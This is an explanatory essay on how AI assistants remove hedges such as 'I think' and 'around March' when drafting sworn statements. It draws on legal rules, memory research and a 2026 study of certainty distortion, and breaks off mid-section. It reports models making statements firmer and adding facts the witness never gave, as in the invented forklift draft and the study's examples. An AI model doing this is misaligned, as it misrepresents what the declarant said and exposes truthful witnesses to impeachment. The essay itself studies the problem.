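# Removing hedges from a witness's recollection in AI-drafted sworn statements

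## Sworn statements and the people who write them

A sworn statement is a written account of facts that a person signs knowing they can be punished for lying in it. Courts read these statements before a witness appears in person, and sometimes in place of an appearance, to learn what the witness saw, heard or did. Only some of these documents involve an oath, but the name commonly covers all of them. The person who signs often did not write the text. Lawyers and police officers have long done the writing, and AI assistants built on large language models (programs that generate text from a prompt) now do some of it.

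People remember some details less clearly than others, and their speech reflects this in phrases like "I think", "around March" and "something like". These are hedges, words or phrases that lower the speaker's commitment to a claim or make it less precise. An AI assistant that turns a spoken recollection into a formal document may drop the hedges and leave flat statements, which present the speaker as simply knowing what they claim. The witness then signs a text that sounds more certain than they were.

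The declarant, ordinarily called the witness, is the person who swears to the statement or signs it as true. The drafter is whoever writes the statement, and may be a lawyer, a police officer, an AI assistant or the declarant themselves.

### What the signature attests

A declarant swears an affidavit before an official. Under the English rules, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, the declarant opens with the words "state on oath" and signs at the end. A commissioner for oaths or another authorised person, independent of the parties, then signs too. Anyone may affirm instead of swearing. If the declarant cannot read, the official must certify that he read the text aloud and that the declarant appeared to understand it. The direction requires no such check for a declarant who can read.

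Under the American federal statute *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a written declaration that the declarant signs and dates as true "under penalty of perjury" has the same force as an affidavit for most purposes, without the need for an official. Depositions and oaths of office are among the exceptions. Congress added the provision in 1976, according to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, and prosecutors can charge a false declaration as perjury even though nobody swore to it. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746* reproduces the model wording: "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct."

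An English witness statement also needs no oath. It ends with a statement of truth, "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true", and an acknowledgement that anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court.

An American declarant declares that the text is true, and an English witness declares a belief that it is true. In both cases a single sentence covers the whole document and cannot mark paragraph 4 as certain and paragraph 5 as doubtful, so any doubt has to appear in the paragraphs themselves. English statements must separate what witnesses know for themselves from matters of information or belief, and must give the source of the latter. That rule sorts facts by their source rather than by how certain the witness is, so a dim memory of something the witness saw still counts as the witness's own knowledge.

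In England's Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial disputes, witnesses who sign a statement for trial must also confirm that on important points they have stated honestly "how well I recall matters" and whether documents refreshed their memory. *Practice Direction 57AC* (Campbell, 2023) sets out the full wording, which has applied since April 2021.

### Where paper stands in for the witness

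The written text matters most where a judge decides without hearing the witness. American courts do this at summary judgment, when one side argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to settle. Justia's *Rule 56* requires an affidavit or declaration used at this stage to rest on personal knowledge, meaning what the witness perceived firsthand, and to contain facts that would be admissible in evidence. A formal affidavit is no longer necessary, and a § 1746 declaration can be used instead, according to the official note in govinfo's *Rule 57* (2011).

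John Russell's case shows that sworn statements can help decide whether a lawsuit reaches a jury. Russell, a labourer at an Indianapolis grain elevator, sued for race and age discrimination after his employer moved him to heavier work, refused him a promotion and kept him off an overtime crew. The company filed affidavits that gave other reasons. Russell answered with his deposition (his sworn answers to questions before trial) and a later affidavit. Chief Judge Posner (1995), in *John T. Russell, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Acme-evans Company*, disregarded the parts of the affidavit that contradicted the deposition and upheld judgment for the company, so no jury heard Russell's case.

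The company had more success with its wording. A supervisor had sworn that the man who got the promotion "demonstrated a mechanical aptitude". Posner called this an invitation to probe deeper, but Russell had not questioned the supervisor under oath about what he meant or how he knew, so the phrase stood. An unhedged written statement keeps its full force until someone pays to test it, and Posner acknowledged that an hourly-paid worker may not be able to afford that.

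*Part 32 Evidence* (2011) sets the general rule in England that evidence at hearings other than the trial is given by witness statement. This covers interim applications, in which a party asks for an order while the case is still running. For the most intrusive orders, such as one freezing a person's assets or permitting a search, the evidence must be an affidavit. At trial, the witness statement stands as the witness's evidence in chief unless the court orders otherwise. It replaces the account the witness would give aloud in answer to questions from their own side, so the first searching questions they answer in court may come from the opponent.

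Written accounts carry similar weight in some proceedings where people often have no lawyer. A judge may grant a temporary protective order against a violent partner after reading the applicant's sworn account and before hearing the other side. An asylum applicant usually files a written account early on, and an official later compares the applicant's spoken answers with it and expects them to match.

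### Why the drafter usually chooses the words

In England, Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words "if practicable". *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, reports that solicitors usually prepare these statements. In the United States, Posner observed that lawyers draft almost all affidavits filed in litigation, and he thought a comparison of the diction in Russell's deposition and affidavit made it plain that a lawyer had drafted Russell's. In the Seventh Circuit's *Linzie Ledbetter v. Good Samaritan Ministries*, two witnesses had signed one-page affidavits declaring true "each and every fact attributed to me" in their side's motion. The court thought one could infer that they were parroting their lawyers, although it had accepted the same form of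 affidavit in an earlier case.

Lawyers draft statements for witnesses partly because the form is exacting. A statement must be in the first person and in numbered paragraphs, usually in chronological order, with a source for every matter of belief. Even the rule that dates must appear in figures encourages a drafter to include a date. Witnesses also seldom know which parts of their story the case depends on. The lawyer's knowledge of this makes the statement shorter and more useful to the court, but it can also distort the witness's account. Mr Justice Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, a passage from his judgment in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, noted that the drafting lawyer is inevitably conscious of what the witness's words mean for the issues, and that a statement may go through several versions before it is final.

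None of this is improper in itself. By signing, the declarant accepts another person's wording as their own evidence, which is known as adoption. The stricter regime in the Business and Property Courts expressly lets a lawyer take main responsibility for drafting, as long as the content stays within the record or notes of what the witness said.

### How AI assistants entered the work

AI reached lawyers partly through software they already had. The Civil Justice Council mentions transcription tools inside practice-management programs, and describes a solicitor who might use AI to improve the grammar of a statement or find a better way to put what the witness said. In its view, such use seems to go beyond what the stricter regime permits. It expects that people will soon find it hard to tell whether AI was used to produce a document.

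In police work, the declarant may be a member of the public or an officer. Hertfordshire Constabulary worked on ADA, a tool that the Open University describes as transcribing recorded conversations between police and victims or witnesses into witness statements. The victim or witness is the declarant, and software drafts the statement in place of an officer. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, which covers interviews with victims of domestic abuse, reports that the first version's statements were less readable than the average officer's. According to press reports cited in VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, several other forces in England and Wales had begun using commercial tools to turn officer interviews into court statements, and some have since been told to stop until they complete proper assessments.

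In the United States, the better-known AI products draft the officer's own report. Some use typed notes, some interview the officer aloud, and the most ambitious use body-camera recordings with no direct involvement from the officer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Police in Warren, Michigan, tried one of the body-camera products, Axon's Draft One. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* found that officers had to write only 10% of each report's narrative but had to attest that all of it represented their perspective. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, described the difficulty in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026): "The language model was not there, only the officer was."

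People also go to an assistant directly. The Civil Justice Council quotes guidance to English judges which recognises that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have, and the Council thinks it inevitable that people without lawyers will produce court documents with chatbots. People who have other advice use them too. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* describes *Godwin v Godwin*, an English case of April 2026 in which the defendant and his former wife said that they had written their statements themselves and then used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. The original drafts were missing, and the court had no good way to test what ChatGPT had changed.

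A lawyer may not know that a witness used AI to draft a statement. After an expert's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* turned out to contain fake citations, the American court suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI in drafting (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

A solicitor or an officer who takes a statement hears the witness speak and may keep notes. When a witness types into a chatbot instead, nobody else hears the account, and the chat may be the only record of the first wording, if the witness keeps it.

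### The forklift brakes

In an invented example, a warehouse worker is in a dispute with his employer over whether he reported a problem with a forklift. He asks an assistant for a statement he can sign and tells it: "I think it was around March that I told Dana about the forklift brakes. She said something like she'd look into it. I'm pretty sure Tom was there." The draft reads: "In March 2024 I informed Dana that the forklift brakes were defective. She stated that she would look into it. Tom was present."

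| The worker's words | The draft | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it was around March" | "In March 2024" | "I think" and "around" are gone; a year appears |
| "I told Dana about the forklift brakes" | "I informed Dana that the forklift brakes were defective" | "told" becomes "informed"; a topic becomes a specific report |
| "She said something like she'd look into it" | "She stated that she would look into it" | "something like" is gone; "said" becomes "stated" |
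| "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" | "Tom was present" | "I'm pretty sure" is gone; "there" becomes "present" |

Some of the draft's changes only make the vocabulary more formal. The rest remove hedges and invent facts.

The AI added the year and the word "defective," neither of which came from the worker's account. He gave no year, and he said only that he had talked to Dana about the brakes. He might have told her that they had failed, that they squealed, or that they were due for a service. The AI's guesses may be correct, and the worker may confirm them as soon as he reads them.

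The worker did say that Tom was there, but "Tom was present" omits how sure the worker said he was. A reader who checks the draft for things the worker never said will notice "2024" but miss this omission.

Checks on AI drafts tend to be of that kind. Draft One plants obvious errors for officers to find and delete. In the demonstration that WXYZ watched, one was a suspect's alibi "involving a time loop". Catching that error shows that an officer read the draft, but not that he would notice a missing "I think". Errors that the AI itself introduces can be serious too. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test on a past case in which Draft One produced a claim of earlier threats against a woman's life, although the woman said in the footage that there were no threats. The reviewing officer could catch that error by comparing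 the draft with the recording.

Deleting "around" from "around March" makes both kinds of change. "Around March" could mean late February or early April, and "in March" could not, so the deletion makes the claim narrower as well as firmer. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of change call for different evidence. A repair log or an email might establish the year, but no company record will show how sure the worker was about Tom. If the worker signs the draft without noticing the change, the only evidence of his doubt is the message he typed to the assistant.

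## What words of doubt report, and what changes when they are deleted

The worker's phrase "I think it was around March" contains two hedges. "Around" makes the date approximate, and "I think" means he could be wrong even about the approximate date. If a reviewer restores only one of them, the statement still sounds more certain than the worker was.

### Approximators and shields

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, found that doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit expressed a good deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself, not only about its emotional and ethical side. The paper distinguishes two kinds of hedge in their talk. Approximators make the content of a claim vaguer. For example, "his feet were sort of blue" covers a wider range of colours than "his feet were blue". Shields, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue",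 leave the content alone but lower the speaker's commitment to it.

Each group has subtypes, which Gribanova and Gaidukova apply to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*. Rounders such as "around" and "about" turn an exact value into a range. Adaptors such as "sort of" let a word cover a case it does not quite fit. A plausibility shield ("I think", "probably") marks the claim as the speaker's uncertain view. An attribution shield ("according to Dana") names someone else as the source of the claim.

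A drafter can usually tell an approximator from a shield by checking whether deleting the hedge changes whether the witness is right, given the same facts. If the worker spoke to Dana on 27 February, "around March" is true and "in March" is false, so "around" was part of his claim. If Tom was at home that day, the worker was wrong when he said he was "pretty sure" Tom was there, and he is equally wrong when he signs "Tom was present". Deleting "pretty sure" doesn't change the claim about Tom, but it commits the worker to that claim without reservation.

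Moving a hedge can also make a witness sound less certain than he was, even without adding any words of doubt. When the worker said "I think it was around March that I told Dana", he took it as given that he told her and expressed doubt only about the date. A draft might change this to "I think I told Dana about the forklift brakes around March". That keeps both hedges, but a reader could now think the worker doubts whether he told Dana at all, which is the point he and his employer dispute.

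### What "I think" describes

Hardly anyone hears "I think Tom was there" as a remark about the worker's own mind. Taken literally, it is one, and it would be true as long as he thought so, even if Tom had spent the day at home. The philosopher J. O. Urmson named verbs used this way in his 1952 article *Parenthetical verbs*. A speaker can move them around the sentence almost as if they were in brackets, as in "Tom was there, I think." According to Freitag, Urmson held that someone who says "I believe" in this way is not describing their own psychology.

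The speaker's main point is then the part about Tom. According to *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, the verb at the front often indicates the claim's source and reliability. Editors may be tempted to delete "I think" partly because the shorter sentence keeps the main point and loses only the information about reliability. Most business writing can do without that information, but it may be what a judge most needs from a sworn statement.

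"Hear" and "see" work in the same way, and deleting them can do more harm. If the worker says "I heard Tom was there" and the draft reads "Tom was there", second-hand information now looks like something the worker observed. In England, the draft would also break the rule on naming the source of such information.

Some drafters keep the hedge but put it in the past tense. "I believed that Tom was present" sounds like a formal version of "I think Tom was there", but it describes what the worker thought on the day of the conversation. He is unsure of his memory now, but he may have had no doubt that day, with Tom standing next to him.

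### Inference, habit and boilerplate

Some words that look like hedges report something other than doubt, and some report nothing much.

People say "it must have been March" when they have worked out the month rather than remembered it, though the phrase can sound more emphatic than "it was March". The worker might reason that the conversation must have been in March because he had just come back from a holiday. His conclusion is only as reliable as his memory of the holiday and of the order of events. If the draft reads "it was March", the reader can't tell that he inferred the month, and the employer's lawyer has no way of knowing that a holiday booking could settle the matter.

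Many speakers also say "I think" out of habit or courtesy. When the worker says "I think I should mention that I've been there nine years", he has no doubt about the nine years, and a drafter can delete the phrase without changing the claim or its strength. But in his next sentence, the same two words express real doubt. In conversation, listeners can often tell the difference from tone of voice. The psychologists Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), reviewing research on memory for conversation, point out that written transcripts lose the spoken emphasis that helps listeners understand what someone means. A chatbot that receives typed text also lacks this emphasis. It could ask "Are you sure about that?" Otherwise, it has to guess whether the phrase expresses doubt.

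"To the best of my recollection" is often boilerplate. At the start of a statement, it applies equally to the worker's own name and to Tom's presence, so the reader can't tell which he doubts. Deleting it there changes very little. If "I'm pretty sure" is deleted from the sentence about Tom, keeping the opening phrase does not preserve the worker's doubt. But a witness who uses the phrase once, in answer to a single question, may well mean it.

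| What the witness says | After deletion | Does the claim change? | Does its firmness change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "around March" | "in March" | Yes, it becomes narrower | Yes, he now vouches for the month |
| "something like she'd look into it" | "she would look into it" | Yes, a rough version becomes a definite one | Yes, he now vouches for that version |
| "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" | "Tom was there" | No | Yes |
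| "I heard Tom was there" | "Tom was there" | The claim about Tom stays; its source disappears | Yes |
| "It must have been March" | "It was March" | The date stays; the reasoning disappears | Usually, because a conclusion now reads as a memory |
| "I think I should mention my nine years there" | "I have worked there for nine years" | No | No |
| "To the best of my recollection", over the whole statement | Nothing in its place | No | Hardly |

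### Why a flat statement presents the speaker as knowing

Cutting "I'm pretty sure Tom was present" to "Tom was present" makes the statement sound certain, even though it adds no word of certainty. This is because a declarative sentence states how the world is, and Benton and van Elswyk (2020) observe in *Hedged Assertion* that a speaker who uses one is committed to the world being that way.

Many philosophers think the commitment is stronger still, and that a person should assert something only if they know it. This is called the knowledge norm of assertion. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the best-known defence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists the idea among the most prominent proposals about what knowledge requires of us. A related claim is that anyone who asserts something conveys that they know it, even a liar who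 breaks the norm by saying it.

Ordinary conversation offers some evidence for both claims. If the worker says "Tom was there", Dana can naturally reply "How do you know?", which assumes that he does know. And "Tom was there, but I don't know whether he was" sounds contradictory, although both halves could be true at once. With a hedge, "I think Tom was there, but I don't know" is a normal thing to say.

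Critics of the norm reply that people constantly assert what they only think likely. If someone asks where Dana is, a colleague might answer "She's in the warehouse" because she usually is at that hour. Nobody would accuse him of breaking a rule if she turned out to be at lunch. In its strongest form, the objection is that a speaker can properly assert something they think is less than 50% likely, for instance that the favourite will win an eight-runner race. Defenders answer that speakers who are guessing tend to prefer "my guess is", which suggests that the unhedged statement would have conveyed more.

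The critics seem right about casual talk, where everyone can see that the speaker is guessing and little depends on the answer. Their examples are weaker evidence about sworn statements. A judge who reads "Tom was present" cannot see that the worker was guessing, and expects that the worker knew because American and English rules address personal knowledge. So even someone who rejects the knowledge norm in general can accept that an unhedged sentence in an affidavit presents the witness as knowing.

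Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge changes what the listener is entitled to believe on the speaker's word and reduces the speaker's responsibility. Deleting the hedge reverses both effects. If the worker's "I'm pretty sure Tom was there" becomes "Tom was present," a judge may reasonably treat Tom's presence as a fact on the worker's word, not just as likely. If the shift records then put Tom at another site, the worker has to answer for a claim he never made that strongly.

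### Why the coarse answer is often the accurate one

Research on memory suggests that a vaguer answer, such as "around March" rather than "in March", is often the better one. Editors tend to treat it as a date that the witness has not bothered to make precise.

A witness who swears to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth makes two promises that conflict. "Between noon and midnight" will very probably include the time of an afternoon accident but leaves out most of what a court wants to know, while "5:23 p.m." is informative but much more likely to be wrong. Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) reports three experiments on how people choose it.

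They gave 40 students at the University of Haifa 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, once with a narrow interval (two years, for the Berlin Wall) and once with a wide one (ten years). The wide intervals were on average about five times the width of the narrow ones. The students then imagined that they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of their two answers to give.

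The students' narrow answers were right 32% of the time and their wide answers 75%. They gave the committee the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of all the answers they gave the committee were correct. The narrow answers they chose to give were right half the time. When they gave the wide answer instead, it was right 67% of the time, and the narrow answer they held back would have been right only 21% of the time.

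Those last two figures matter for AI drafts because an assistant that deletes "around" from a statement makes more precise the answers that the witness chose to leave loose, rather than a random selection. In this experiment, those were the questions on which precise answers were least accurate. If an editor had replaced every wide answer with the student's own narrow one, accuracy on those questions would have fallen from 67% to 21%.

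In a second experiment, 32 students also estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were overconfident, more so about their narrow answers than their wide ones. On average, they gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being right, but 28% were; they gave their wide answers a 71% chance, and 65% were right. Even among narrow answers that students rated as 100% certain, only 69% were correct. Students' confidence in the narrow answer predicted which of the two they chose 81% of the time, so they seem to have followed a simple rule of being precise when it felt safe enough and vague otherwise.

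Rewards affect how confident people need to be before they give a precise answer. In a third experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues paid students 5 shekels for a correct narrow answer to half of the questions and 2 shekels for the rest. A correct wide answer always earned 1 shekel, and a wrong answer always lost 1. The students gave narrow answers to 29% of the better-paid questions and 19% of the others, but only 45% of the better-paid narrow answers were correct, compared with 65% of the others. The researchers estimated that the higher reward had lowered the confidence students required for a narrow answer from 74% to 58%. A form with a box for the date, or an assistant that asks "On what date did this happen?", could plausibly lead a witness to give a precise answer with less confidence, though the experiment did not test this.

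These students were answering quiz questions, not recalling something that had happened to them, and the researchers had fixed the intervals in advance. Goldsmith and colleagues assume that verbal qualifiers such as "reddish" work much like numerical intervals, but say this still needs testing. They do describe one study of a witnessed event, in which Fisher (1996) asked people to recall a filmed robbery. Fisher was surprised to find that their accounts were as accurate after 40 days as they had been soon after the film, at about 90%. The people had stayed accurate by giving less precise descriptions. *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky, 2005) starts from the same fact, that people often remember the gist of an event after forgetting its details.

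Witnesses do not always match the precision of their answers to their memory on their own. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, a later study, found that people also want their answers to be informative enough to be worth giving. "Some time in the last few years" may be all a witness can safely say about a date, but few people would be content with that answer. Some witnesses will therefore say "March" when their memory supports only "spring", and a drafter who faithfully copies their words will copy the false precision too.

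### How people date events

Dates are especially prone to this, because people seldom remember them directly. Friedman (1993) concluded in a research review, *Memory for the time of past events*, that human memory has no single, natural code for time. People have to construct the order of their past repeatedly, from whatever clues they can find.

People judge when an event happened partly by how long ago it seems and partly by where it fits into a familiar pattern, such as the seasons or the working week. According to *Development of temporal reconstructive abilities* (2016), Friedman's review found considerable evidence that people use patterns and little that they use a sense of distance, although later research gave distance a larger role. That sense of distance seems to fade quickly. In *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997) found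 that people could distinguish the ages of stories from the television programme that they had seen within the past month or two, but mostly could not do so for older stories. The same people dated major news events accurately however old they were, presumably because those events connect with so much else.

*When did this happen?* (Neusar and Rubínová, 2022) reviews diary research suggesting that people recall the date outright for fewer than one in five of the events they have experienced. When they do, they are right about 80% of the time. For other events, they infer the date from routines and landmarks. Someone who remembers that an unwelcome phone call came on the way to volleyball practice can work out that it was a Wednesday, but not which Wednesday.

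Neusar and Rubínová tested this with couples. One partner secretly kept a diary of the other's life or collected dated events from personal records, and the other then dated the events while thinking aloud. People dated events more accurately when they could connect them directly with a landmark, such as the return from a holiday. This was true both of events a few weeks old and of events three to five years old. A witness who told a manager about squeaking brakes on an ordinary working day is unlikely to have a landmark for dating that conversation.

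*Memory for unique personal events* (Thompson, 1982) provides the most useful measurement for the forklift example. Sixteen students spent a semester writing down one-off events from their own and their roommates' lives. The roommates did not learn of the study until about a week before the test. Everyone then tried to date the events using a blank calendar. The median error grew by about one day for each week since the event, up to about 14 weeks. The students who had written the events down did no better than their roommates. Everyone occasionally made errors of 45 days or more.

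Over longer periods the errors become very large. The psychologist Gert Storms tested himself on 2,691 notes from a diary he had kept for 24 years and never reread. He dated 2% of the events correctly and was wrong by about a year and a half on average (Storms, 2024, *If My Memory Serves Me Well*). One man's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that if the conversation with Dana was several years ago, the worker may be unable to tell whether the year in the draft is right.

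### How often "in March" would be wrong

Thompson's result, one day of error per week, allows a rough calculation. Suppose the worker's best guess is the middle of March, around the 16th, and he is speaking 14 weeks later, in late June. His median error would be about 14 days, so the true date would lie between 2 and 30 March only about half the time, and that range covers almost the whole month.

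If the errors follow a bell curve with the same median error, the conversation falls in March about 54% of the time, in February and April about 21% each, and earlier or later in the remaining few per cent of cases. So "in March" would be wrong about 46% of the time, compared with about 14% for "around March" if that means any date from 15 February to 15 April.

| When the worker makes the statement | Median error | "In March" is wrong | "Around March" is wrong |
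|---|---|---|---|
| Early May, after 7 weeks | 7 days | 14% | under 1% |
| Late June, after 14 weeks | 14 days | 46% | 14% |
| Mid-September, after 26 weeks | 26 days | 69% | 43% |

The September row extends Thompson's trend well beyond the 14 weeks he measured, so it is only a guess about the direction. All three rows assume that the worker is as likely to date an event too early as too late. They also treat him as an average student recalling an average event, and leave out the occasional very large errors Thompson found. A good landmark would reduce every figure in the table. The gap between the last two columns would remain in any realistic version, because a wider period always includes more of the possible dates.

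An error of this kind can harm a truthful witness. Suppose the worker told Dana about the brakes on 27 February, and Dana was on leave for all of March. "Around March" fits those facts, but "In March 2024 I informed Dana" contradicts them, and the employer can use the leave records to argue that the conversation never took place. The worker would then have to explain that he had never been sure of the month, even though he signed a statement that gave it without qualification.

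### What people keep of a conversation

The worker's "something like" concerns Dana's words, and this hedge too probably reflects how much he remembers. In the studies that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin reviewed, people who tried to recall a conversation a few minutes to a few weeks later reproduced between 0% and 20% of its ideas. In one of these studies, 128 people had a seven-minute chat and tried to recall it five minutes later. They recalled the gist of 10% of the ideas on average, with individual results ranging from 0% to 40%.

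People remember their own half of a conversation better than the other person's. In another of these studies, participants were able after three or four days to recall 6% of what they had said and 3% of what the other person had said. The worker's memory of what he told Dana is therefore somewhat more reliable than his memory of what she answered.

The reviewers judged that what people recall is mostly right, though the figures vary widely. One study found errors in 7% of what people reported. In another, 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common mistakes in that study were reporting something read beforehand, or something inferred that nobody had said. For example, Dana might have nodded and written a note on her hand, and the worker might sincerely remember her saying she would look into it.

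The best-known case is John Dean, the White House counsel who testified in 1973 about his conversations with President Nixon. His testimony was so detailed that it drew the attention of memory researchers. After tape recordings came to light, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared the testimony with the tapes for two conversations, as Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin recount. Dean had sworn that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon leaning over to an aide and saying "a million dollars is no problem". On the tape, Nixon says that Dean could get a million dollars in cash and that he, Nixon, knows where. Dean dated the conversation to 13 March, but it took place on 21 March.

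Neisser concluded that Dean was wrong about many details but right about the fundamental facts. Dean's errors disappear when his account is put in less specific terms. "In March Nixon told us, in effect, that we could get a million dollars" would have been correct, and it would have done nearly the same damage to Nixon. Dean, not an assistant or a lawyer, supplied the false precision, and he evidently believed it.

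People can rarely produce the exact words of a conversation unaided, but they can sometimes recognise them. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite an experiment in which people could tell transcripts of their own conversations from paraphrases. This is little help to the worker, who has no transcript. A note made at the time would have helped him more. In 2018, Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin knew of no research on how such notes affect memory for a conversation. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) describes a later study, which found that writing a record soon after a conversation makes the conversation easier to recall later. The record may also be more complete than anything the person could recall by then.

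Drawing on research of this kind, an Australian judge held that evidence should be drafted in a form that matches the witness's actual memory, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*. A witness who remembers only the gist of a conversation should give it in indirect speech ("she said that she would"), not as dialogue in quotation marks.

The assistant's draft passes half of this test. "She stated that she would look into it" is indirect speech, so a reader will not take it for a quotation, and for many conversations a fair paraphrase is enough. But the worker's "something like" may have covered the substance of Dana's answer as well as her wording. "I'll look into it" is a promise to act, "I'll mention it to someone" is a weaker promise, and "OK, thanks" is no promise at all. The worker could have come away from any of these answers with the impression that Dana would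 look into it. Without "something like", his statement commits him to the first, which matters if the dispute is about what the company undertook to do about the brakes.

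## How language models change the certainty of what they rewrite

The AI draft of the worker's statement dropped every hedge he used. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often real models do something similar. The researchers had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, then checked whether each sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. They tested no legal text and name law as a field that still needs testing, so their results are indirect evidence about witness statements.

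### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for cases where a rewrite that should keep a text's meaning changes how certain it sounds, such as turning "X may cause Y" into "X causes Y". The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than the original, and the researchers also report each direction separately.

This definition fits shields such as "I'm pretty sure" better than approximators such as "around", and it does not cover invented details such as "2024". Rates of certainty distortion therefore cover only some of the errors in the worker's draft.

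The researchers first tried existing software that scores each text's certainty separately. It detected when a text became more hedged but often missed added emphasis. For example, it gave "suggested" and "strongly support" almost identical scores because "suggested" was already near the top of its scale. The researchers then had another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare each original with its rewrite. Without being told which was which, the model rated on a five-point scale which text sounded more certain. It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two ratings agreed on the direction of the shift but not its size, the researchers used the smaller one. If the ratings pointed in opposite directions, they reported the pair separately as inconsistent.

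To check this automated judge, they recruited American adults with university degrees and kept the answers of 129 who passed quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs of texts, from a pool of 240. People often disagreed about which text sounded more certain. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's verdict better than a randomly chosen reader would, but individual readers may still see a shift where the judge detects none.

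The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty where there should be none. In an early trial on 100 pairs of texts meant to be equally certain, it reported a change in 13 and gave inconsistent answers on 25. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly, since the researchers also found it hard to agree on them. The judge was much better at detecting deliberate changes, and identified 99 of 100 weakened texts and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. A measured distortion rate of 10% or 15% may therefore be partly noise, but noise alone can't explain a rate of 50%.

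### Single sentences

Models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and, in a separate task, rewrote each one as a *New York Times* journalist might. For the medical material, models paraphrased 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain, and separately simplified them for patients.

The table gives the share of sentences that came out more or less certain, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

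| Model | Science: more certain | Science: less certain | X-ray: more certain | X-ray: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 19.0% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.5% | 24.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 42.9% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 33.4% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 33.5% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 19.9% |

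Claude, Gemini and Qwen strengthened sentences 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. The smallest OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, strengthened and weakened science sentences about equally often, but it strengthened X-ray sentences three times as often as it weakened them. Llama was also balanced on science sentences but weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them. Llama's X-ray result may depend on how certainty was judged. When Belem and colleagues scored Llama's X-ray paraphrases with the best of the older software, 11.8% became more certain and only 1.2% became less certain.

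Models changed certainty most often when rewriting news, where Gemini changed it in 75.3% of sentences and Claude in 74.8%. The lowest rate was 12.5%, when gpt-5.4-nano simplified X-ray sentences.

These averages include many sentences that had few or no hedges to lose. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain science sentences. Models strengthened 25% to 30% of the uncertain X-ray sentences but generally weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Some of this strengthening is unavoidable, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than to become more doubtful. That does not explain why strengthening was more common than weakening, because sentences that start out certain have more room to become doubtful, and the researchers compared groups of equal size.

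Some of the changes closely resemble those in the forklift draft. A model rewrote an X-ray report's statement that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size" as "The heart is a normal size." Gemini paraphrased a claim that happiness "may be strongest" after a first birth, changing "may be" to "is".

Most of the shifts were small. When only rewrites judged "clearly" more or less certain are counted, the distortion rate in news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. Among these clear shifts, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A slight shift that may not matter in a magazine article could matter a good deal in a sworn statement if it affects the only sentence about Tom.

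The wording of the prompts also affects how far these figures apply to statements. For the science paraphrases, the researchers told models to avoid copying phrases from the original. A model that follows this instruction has to replace "may" with something else, and few people who want a statement tidied up would ask for that. The researchers did not give this instruction for the X-ray paraphrases, and distortion rates were lower, at 24% to 38%. For simplifying X-ray sentences, they told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models distorted certainty less often than when they paraphrased. The X-ray results are therefore probably the better guide to careful drafting, although a radiologist's note is very different from a worker's memory of a conversation.

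### Larger models

Between March and May 2026, Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the companies. They used news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing, the tasks with the most distortion in each field.

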